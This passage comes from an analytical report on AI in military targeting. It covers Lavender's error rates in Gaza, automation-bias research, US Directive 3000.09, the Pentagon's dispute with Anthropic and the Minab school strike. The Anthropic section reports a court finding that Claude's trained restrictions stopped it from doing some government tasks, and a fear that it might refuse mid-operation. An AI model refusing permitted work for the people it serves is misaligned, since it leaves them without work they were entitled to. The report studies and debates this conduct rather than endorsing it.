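With 37,000 names and an error rate of 10 per cent, Lavender would have marked 3,700 people wrongly. A check that caught one in ten of these mistakes would leave 3,330, one that caught half would leave 1,850, and one that caught nine in ten would leave 370.

All three inputs are uncertain. The army denies that a kill list of 37,000 people existed. Four of +972 Magazine's sources gave the figure, but B. described it as a peak and said the number changed whenever officers changed the threshold. It also counts people Lavender marked, not all of whom the army attacked. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while another said the tracking lists grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza.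 So the 1,850 is not a count of people Israel killed by mistake. The number of deaths could also be higher than the number of wrong names, because a strike on a wrongly marked man at home would often kill his family too.

The error rate has several weaknesses. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent through chance alone, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000 names. The staff also reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so a ministry employee might count as a correct result without being a lawful target. The rate probably rose when officers lowered the threshold, as B. said they did on days when they ran out of targets, because the evidence for the added names was weaker. He recalled that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers.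 RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says nothing indicates that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

Nobody knows what share of errors the officers caught. Half is an assumption for this example, and it is probably far too high when officers check only whether the target is a man.

Lavender could have been more accurate than human analysts and still put many more innocent people at risk, because analysts working by hand could identify only a small number of people. If they had prepared 500 targets and been wrong about a fifth of them, they would have made 100 errors, far fewer than Lavender's 3,700. No error rate has been published for the analysts' work, so nobody can say that Lavender's was worse. B. trusted the software more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and the army told the Post that its tools had made targeting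 more accurate and reduced civilian harm.

### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

The best-known military example involved a crew's mistake, although people often cite it as a machine's. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, compared the crew's reports with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The data showed an aircraft climbing on a commercial route and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members had taken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain it was descending. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew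 to misread correct information.

The case is more a warning about human review under pressure than about trust in computers. The Israeli officers checking targets in October 2023 were doing so soon after a massacre, and B. said that everyone there had lost people. In that state, they might have misjudged a target whether or not a machine had proposed it.

Two accidents with the Patriot air defence system in 2003 are closer to examples of automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes how faults in the system's automated tracking and identification, and a habit of relying on its automated settings, contributed to three deaths.

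Horowitz and Kahn also ran one of the few large experiments on automation bias with a military task. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten scored rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to identify it. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI, and could keep their answer or change it. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

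Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation. The predicted chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. The researchers interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on an AI's advice over 25 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for those who got them all right. Participants also changed their answers about three percentage points more often in harder rounds.

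These figures do not show how many machine errors people catch, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. The researchers came closer to measuring this by looking at changes that either corrected a mistake or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among participants who had done badly in practice and had little background in AI, about half of these changes were corrections. With more background in AI, the share rose to nearly 70 per cent. Training reviewers could therefore help, although the researchers measured existing knowledge, not the effect of training.

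The experiment probably makes human checking look better than it was in Gaza. Participants formed their own opinion before they saw the machine's answer, whereas an officer checking Lavender's list began with a name that the software had already marked. But the participants were members of the public identifying pictures of aircraft, and they had less experience and less at stake than intelligence officers. Horowitz and Kahn list their use of the public as a limitation and suggest testing people who work in national security.

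In a more recent experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants checked facts online with the help of AI predictions. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, but still gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own judgement. The best policy in their setting was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and pass the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction.

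Applied to Gaza, that policy would look uncomfortably like what +972 Magazine's sources described, with software deciding the cases that scored high. But the policy depends on knowing how often the AI is right when it is confident, and on deciding how much harm from its mistakes is acceptable. Lavender's users had an accuracy estimate from one sample, taken before the threshold changed. They also could not undo a strike, whereas a fact-checking site can correct a wrong label the next day.

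The share of Lavender's errors that human reviewers caught is unknown. No experiment can establish it now, but the army could have measured it in an exercise by adding the names of people it knew to be civilians to the lists and counting how many the reviewers removed. If they had removed few, the army would have learned, before anyone relied on human review, that it added little.

### Inquiries, courts and suppliers

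The military's reviews after strikes did little to uncover such errors. Eleven officers told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, which made it hard to judge whether its estimates had been accurate. By December 2024, a panel appointed by the chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes. The military had dismissed two officers, both over a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers, and prosecutors had charged nobody.

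South Africa has accused Israel of genocide before the International Court of Justice, and in November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The warrants are mainly about depriving civilians of food and other essentials. Neither court appears to have ruled on the Gospel or Lavender. To do so, judges would need records showing what an officer saw before approving a target.

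Private companies have supplied some of the army's computing. The London Review of Books reports that Google gave the army access to tools for analysing data and text, that the army's use of OpenAI's GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud increased twentyfold, and that Amazon provided it with more storage. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft was responding to surveillance rather than targeting, but the data the Gospel uses includes intercepted calls.

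In March 2026, writing for the British campaign group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes called on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules exist (*AI-based targeting in armed conflict*). They argue that the hoped-for benefits to civilians should not outweigh the harm seen in actual wars, where attacks have multiplied with little human evaluation. The IDF says it intends to keep using the technology, which it considers lawful and helpful in reducing harm to civilians.

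## American rules on fielding autonomous weapons and AI, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon wrote its policy on autonomous weapons under much less pressure than Israel's military faced when it loosened its limits on strikes within hours of the Hamas attack. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, and a successor, Kathleen Hicks, reissued it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, as part of a wider effort to get AI to the troops faster.

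The directive is internal policy, not a statute. It binds the whole department, but the department's leaders can rewrite it or waive parts of it. It also covers only weapons, so it probably doesn't apply to software like Lavender.

### Which weapons need senior review

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it selects and attacks targets by itself, even if an operator can watch it and call off an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets and steer to the one the operator picks by itself.

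An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. A working group that includes lawyers and testing officials advises them. The directive sets no deadline for either approval.

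At the development stage, the three officials mostly examine designs and plans. They must verify that the weapon will allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," that it will finish an attack within the intended time and area or else stop or ask for instructions, and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

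Before the weapon is fielded, testers must have assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need training in its limits, and lawyers must have finished their review. The directive calls for unintended engagements to fall "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," but gives no figure for what is acceptable.

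Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects such as incoming missiles
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same limit to objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

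Exempt weapons must still go through testing and a legal review.

In cases of "urgent military need," any of the officials who sign approvals may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive does not define the phrase, put an expiry date on waivers or require a senior review afterwards. A waiver covers only the senior approvals and the checks attached to them. Other parts of the directive also require testing and legal review, so a weapon fielded quickly under a waiver should still get both.

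### An invented loitering munition

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose the Army proposes one that searches a square five kilometres wide for up to 40 minutes and attacks the first vehicle it recognizes as a certain model of air-defence radar. An operator watches the video and can call off the attack while the radio link holds.

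A weapon needs no senior review if the answer to any of the four questions in the directive's flow chart is yes. One question is whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or the military intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. This munition is new, so no earlier approval covers it. It is also autonomous, because its operator chooses only a model of radar before launch, not a particular radar. Under the directive's definitions, a type of target "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft" is not a specific group of targets, so choosing a model does not count as selecting the target.

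Other questions on the chart are whether the weapon is a supervised defence for bases or crewed platforms, a supervised defence for uncrewed vehicles or vessels, or limited to non-lethal, non-kinetic force. The answer to each is no, because the munition searches for enemy radars and blows them up. The Army therefore needs senior approval before development and again before fielding, even though the operator can call off an attack.

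The same drone would be semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt from senior review, if the operator picked one radar on the screen and the drone homed in on it, even after losing the radio link. It would also be exempt if the operator already knew where a particular radar was and launched the drone so that its sensor would probably detect nothing else of that kind. The Army would still need approval if it added one of these modes to the original design, because the rules require it for a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. If a later software update added trucks to the target list, the drone would probably need a new senior review, because its targets would differ substantially from those the officials had approved.

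The exemption's weakness is that it depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. Two drones with the same body and sensor can get very different scrutiny even though their software may differ by only one setting. The directive forbids commanders to switch or modify an exempt weapon to work autonomously without specific approval. But a commander would be most tempted to do so when enemy jamming had cut the radio links, which is also when waiting for approval from three officials in Washington would be hardest.

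### The "human in the loop"

The directive does not require a "human in the loop," meaning a person who selects each target, though many people believe it does. Even the Pentagon has described it this way. In June 2026 a defence official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities."

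American policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It requires human judgment, meaning broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of the weapon. An officer who sends the invented munition into an area known to contain enemy radars and few civilians may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody sees the radar before the drone hits it.

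A 2018 government paper, quoted in the primer, says that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the level of judgment required can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. This makes sense for a policy that covers both a ship's missile defence and a drone hunting for vehicles. But the directive gives no example of too little judgment, so a reviewer who wants to reject a weapon on this ground has little to cite. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissued directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons.

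### What is known about the reviews

According to a 2019 statement, no weapon had yet needed senior review. Developers may have had nothing autonomous ready, or they may have kept their designs within the exemptions to avoid the process. The 2023 rewrite of the directive was partly meant to make the process easier to follow. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the rewrite the first major update since 2012. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted an official who stressed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system. In another article, Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, with the addition of the flow chart and the working group but no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

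The public record since then is thin. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether senior reviewers have ever refused a weapon, changed one or taken too long to review one.

Congress should know more, because three annual defence acts have each added a reporting duty. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of changes to the directive within 30 days and explain them. The 2025 act requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires notice to Congress of any waiver. In the Congressional Research Service's summary, the 30-day limit applies to changes in the directive, though other accounts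 sometimes attach it to waivers. If the limit does not cover waivers, notice of one could reach Congress after troops had used the weapon for months.

### The push for speed

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarized for defence contractors. The central one was an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), issued under the second name that the Defense Department has used since September 2025. The strategy set a target of deploying new AI models within 30 days of public release and called for "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military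 AI in Strategy Document*.

In a speech three days later, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers in areas such as testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences," according to an account published by the Air Force's Air University.

A 30-day target is reasonable for much of the department's use of AI. Its GenAI.mil platform offers commercial models to three million personnel, and errors in tasks such as summarizing a memo rarely lead to deaths. The target would be much harder to meet for a model inside an autonomous weapon, because a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms can require new tests and a new senior review.

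The board's power is more worrying because, read literally, it allows the board to waive senior review, which is a policy requirement. The directive, however, gives that decision to the deputy secretary. Congress also might not learn of such a waiver, since the notification law covers waivers issued under the directive. Nothing public suggests that the board has tried this, and the Pentagon could remove the doubt by exempting Directive 3000.09 from the board's authority.

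In April the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it. The chapter suggests that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The revision gives more attention to mitigating civilian harm, although the Pentagon had cut the staff who did this work.

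### Ten days for a legal review

Hegseth's most direct attempt to shorten the weapons review was a memorandum on drone defences, signed on 28 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while the longer paperwork continues. In November, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth had issued a corrected copy.

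Much of this seems sensible. Sharing a finished review saves time without removing a check, and the ten-day limit starts only once the lawyers have the facts. The limit is also somewhat flexible. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer and apparently a reprint of the department's press release, describes reviews as finishing "generally within 10 days."

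Under the memorandum, an official who rejects a request must send written reasons to the task force responsible for counter-drone work. The release mentions no similar duty for an official who approves one, so a reviewer with doubts and little time will find it easier to approve. Many of these defences would also be exempt from senior review, so the lawyers' ten days may be the main chance to find a legal problem before the weapon reaches a base.

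In February 2025, a few weeks after taking office, Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to replace the judge advocates general of the Army, Navy and Air Force, the services' top uniformed lawyers, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. The judge advocates general's offices review new weapons and supply the legal advisers who assist commanders with strikes. A secretary may choose his senior advisers, and no public evidence shows that a weapons review has come out differently since. But a lawyer asked to put a refusal in writing will probably remember that the previous judge advocates general were replaced.

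### The dispute with Anthropic

The "lawful use" terms led to a public fight over whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, the American company Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful uses." Anthropic objected to two such uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights.

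After months of negotiations failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which shut it out of military contracts. He announced this four days before he issued the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing business with it.

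On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found the designation reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users, so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

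Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former senior officials supported the request in a brief, arguing that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons afterwards, without completing the assessment the law requires (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

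The Pentagon has a fair point that commanders cannot depend on software that may refuse a task in the middle of an operation, and that elected officials should decide how the country fights. It could have met this concern by buying from someone else, without declaring Anthropic a security risk. The Pentagon's own rules would also have tested Anthropic's claim about reliability. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon built on Claude would need realistic trials and, unless it was exempt, two senior approvals before anyone used it. But the directive is policy, which the department can waive or rewrite, while "all lawful uses" permits anything the law allows. A supplier that wants a lasting limit on autonomous weapons therefore has little reason to rely on the directive.

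### The overdue revision

Trump ordered the revision of the directive in a national security memorandum of 5 June. The memorandum also told the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline for the update was 3 September.

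The Pentagon seems to have missed it. The revision was still under way in late September, according to press reports, and no new version appears to have been published by early December. If so, the 2023 text still applies, and nobody outside the government knows whether the new version will keep the senior review or the phrase about human judgment.

Outside experts disagree about how much to change. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole "kill chain," the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This could bring target-proposing software under the directive's testing rules, but it could also send the three senior officials more requests than they can handle. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. That would be quicker, but the update would have to address decision support,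 where the military already uses AI most visibly.

While the revision was late, Hegseth announced on 30 September an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots across the armed forces. A memorandum described by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, schedules its initial operations for 1 October 2027. The team building it will try out a way of buying weapons that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Testers who work closely with users can find faults sooner, but a command created to field drones quickly should not be the only judge of whether they are ready.

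### Speed and its limits

The case for speed is strongest when the enemy determines how quickly a military must respond. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said when he announced the command, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The same report attributes about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine to drones. People on a base without a working defence against drones may die while officials deliberate, and nobody is likely to hold those officials responsible. Delay can also harm civilians if the weapon under review is more accurate than the one it would replace. The American government has argued that autonomous functions can improve accuracy.

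These are good reasons to hurry, but they don't show that senior review is what slows the Pentagon down. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum lists four sources of delay: permission to connect systems to networks, access to radio frequencies, repeated safety reviews and legal reviews. Senior review is not among them, and the directive exempts supervised defences against incoming drones from it. If no weapon had needed senior review by 2019, the process can hardly have delayed many before then, though it may have discouraged developers from proposing some. Skipping tests can also cause delays later. American submarine crews could not rely on their untested torpedoes until almost two years into the war with Japan.

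The argument for faster review is therefore convincing for defensive systems and for cutting duplicated paperwork. It is weaker for a weapon like the hypothetical radar hunter, which the Army would develop over months or years and could choose when to use. If a war made such a weapon urgent, the deputy secretary could waive the review under existing rules.

### A legal minimum

Supporters of a statute want to require some human involvement that no secretary can waive. Every other safeguard described here depends on people under pressure to move quickly. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive, the secretary can replace the services' senior lawyers, and a company that insists on its own limits may lose its contracts. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job was to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision, because he trusts the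 military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could make a difference by passing a law that puts people at the centre of decisions to use force.

The Senate's defence bill contained a version of this in June. It would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment." It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

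The main objection is that such a law would be either too strict or too vague. If a person had to approve every target, the law could ban missile defences that must react within seconds, and a drone that lost its radio link would be useless. The approval might also mean little, as with the Israeli officers who spent 20 seconds on a name. The Senate's wording avoids these problems by borrowing the directive's flexible phrase about human judgment, but it does not explain what that judgment must involve, so almost any practice might satisfy it. The United States has resisted a ban on autonomous weapons at the Geneva talks, and its officials would probably oppose a strict rule at home for similar reasons.

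A middle course between the two could build on the directive, which already separates supervised defence from weapons that search for targets. For weapons that search, Congress could require a named commander to set the type of target, the area and the time limit before each launch. It could also make every waiver expire after a fixed period unless the deputy secretary renewed it in writing. These rules would not slow a base's defences or require a person to approve each shot. They also would not cover software that only proposes targets, which would need its own rules.

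## The opening strikes on Iran and the Minab school, February 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American officers prepared their strikes with the Maven Smart System, software that can propose targets. Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover it. In the American strikes, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

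The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces, in a building that had once belonged to the base. The building had been a school for about ten years, so American analysts had a long time to notice the change before there was any time pressure.

Most of what outsiders know about the targeting comes from anonymous sources. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, appeared in September. It draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who said they could share only part of what they knew, and on more than two dozen others who explained procedures or background. The Pentagon has not published its report, so outsiders cannot check these accounts against it.

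### Maven and Claude

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a video-analysis project that operators began using for targeting. Palantir, an American software company, makes the current version, which combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. Albergotti (2026) reports in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that officers plan strikes in the system by clicking, dragging and dropping. It can suggest targets, help rank them, and work out details such as fuel and munitions. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, and some of them help keep the software running at the Florida headquarters of Central Command, which conducted the American strikes.

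Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven. Albergotti describes a modest role, in which Claude quickly scans and summarizes documents and Maven takes in the results. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relying on earlier press reports, says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

The smaller role seems more likely. Albergotti's sources say the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists that people compiled over decades. The figure of 1,000 is also close to the total number of targets hit that day, so somebody may have credited Claude with the whole list. Neither article links Claude to the choice of the Minab school. If the articles are right that the military used Claude, it did so the day after Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

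### The demand for a massive first blow

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and Pentagon officials had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Starting this way is militarily sound, because a missile launcher destroyed in the first hour cannot later fire at American ships. But the United States chose when to attack, and therefore how long its staff had to check the targets.

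The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the demand shortened the time for finalizing targets. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, which includes assessing how each target serves the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. That figure covers only preparing the lists, not the whole review. The officials described a general sense of urgency, although staff could in principle have spent the saved hours checking the intelligence.

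The military calls a fixed site such as the Minab base a deliberate target, meaning one selected in advance. Albergotti's sources say such a site would probably have been on a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. People would then have looked at the site again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

Two days was probably enough to check every site briefly. If comparing a new satellite photograph with an old one takes 15 minutes, 1,000 comparisons take 250 hours, which 11 people could complete in two 12-hour shifts each. Fifteen minutes is a guess, and recent photographs may not have been available for some sites. But Albergotti writes that thousands of people gather intelligence and study images for these target lists, and the check would have needed only a few of them.

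### How a school stayed on the target list

A satellite image from 2013 shows the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The building work ended in about 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, says that by then the watchtowers had gone and there were three public entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The school had also been online for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

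The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees MIDB, the main American database of potential targets, was supposed to keep track of such changes. An analyst noticed them in 2019 but logged remarks about the site in a tool that wasn't connected to MIDB. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. To correct the entry, someone would have had to find the analyst's remarks and copy the information across. Nobody did, although people reviewed the building several times, according to The Decoder. When Bloomberg asked the agency about these flaws, a spokesperson referred in general terms to its analysts' thorough work.

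It isn't clear how explicit the 2019 remarks were. The Decoder's headline describes a note saying that the site was a school, whereas the Los Angeles Times mentions only remarks about modifications. The analyst may have recorded a new fence without knowing what was behind it, but even that would have been a good reason to check the building again before striking it.

The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If that figure is right, the imagery dates from about 2019, when the fence and playground markings were already visible. Its age would then explain less about the strike than it seems to, because reviewers either did not study the picture closely or trusted the database label over what they saw.

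### The checks before the strike

Officials also appear to have ignored warnings that much of the intelligence was old. Three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab, that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly prompted staff to recheck outdated intelligence, and that officials disregarded them for the sake of "expediency". They believed this had contributed directly to the strike. The warnings seem to have been about old entries in general, since nobody has reported one that named the school, but a warning about an entry's age was the kind needed for this site.

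American doctrine also has an optional process called target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started vetting. Just Security points out that, with or without vetting, officers had to confirm the target's current status. Under the doctrine, they are supposed to consult all sources of intelligence and not simply accept a label inherited from a database. Central Command's officers reportedly accepted the label and used it to produce coordinates.

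Lawyers take part in targeting at each level of command, but they could hardly have found the mistake in a file that described the building as part of a naval base. Given that file, a lawyer would have been right to approve the strike. Just Security therefore attributes the failure more to the system than to any individual lawyer. A lawyer who knew nothing about Minab could still have asked for the date of the evidence.

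Better software might have helped, but only after a person had become suspicious. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers who notice something odd about a site commonly have it checked with computer-vision tools, which compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone requested this check for the Minab site.

The building went into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Central Command gave the Guard's navy high priority because it can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The site became one of the targets recommended for the first day, according to people involved in the investigation. They did not explain how much of the recommendation came from the software rather than the officers using it. Either could have ranked the site highly, since the wrong label made it look important.

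### The missing civilian harm review

Civilian harm mitigation staff might still have found the school. The Biden administration built up this capability after an American drone strike in Kabul misidentified its target and killed ten civilians in August 2021. The staff map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and develop ways to strike it with less risk to civilians. Their review was not mandatory, but officials said it had become routine.

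Hegseth dismantled most of these units. People with direct knowledge of the cuts told the Los Angeles Times that several teams had together lost about 90 per cent of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials attributed this both to the cuts and to a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Keeping the other nine specialists would therefore have made no difference at Minab unless commanders had also let them see the plans.

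The newspaper notes that it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site, and there is some reason to doubt that it would have. Ten people working 12-hour shifts for the last two days would have had about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, and the one person who remained would have had less than a minute and a half. A full team with several weeks to prepare could have done much more, but it might have concentrated on targets in crowded cities and passed over a supposed naval building inside a base.

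However, the real base next door was also a target. Video verified by the investigative group Bellingcat shows a Tomahawk hitting it on the same day. Anyone mapping the civilian surroundings of that base would have looked for nearby schools, and this one was easy to find. A specialist could have found the error this way without any reason to doubt the database. The review would probably have worked if someone had had time to do it properly and the planners had listened.

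### The strike and the death toll

The missiles struck between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., during lessons. Just Security estimates that 170 to 264 pupils were present. It counts three missiles, and the Los Angeles Times two. After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the next missile hit that room. Just Security asks whether anyone could have reassessed the target between the impacts or whether the missiles were already on their way. Neither the Pentagon nor the officials who spoke to reporters have answered this publicly.

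The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Weapons experts found that the fragments in photographs were consistent with Tomahawks, and no other country in the war is known to have them. A preliminary American inquiry in early March also concluded that the United States was probably responsible.

Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor announced a total of 156, including 120 pupils, according to a UN document cited in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a story from the Spanish news agency EFE, breaks down the same total: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, and Just Security reports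 at least 165.

Iranian state media gave the highest figure, 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab. The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026) gives "up to 168" as the total number of deaths, so someone may have mistaken a total for a count of children. The prosecutor's figure seems the most reliable because the breakdown matches it, though it too comes from Iranian officials.

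### Competing explanations

Officials involved in the investigation said that small failures had accumulated, with no single catastrophic decision. The public argument has mostly been about whether to blame AI.

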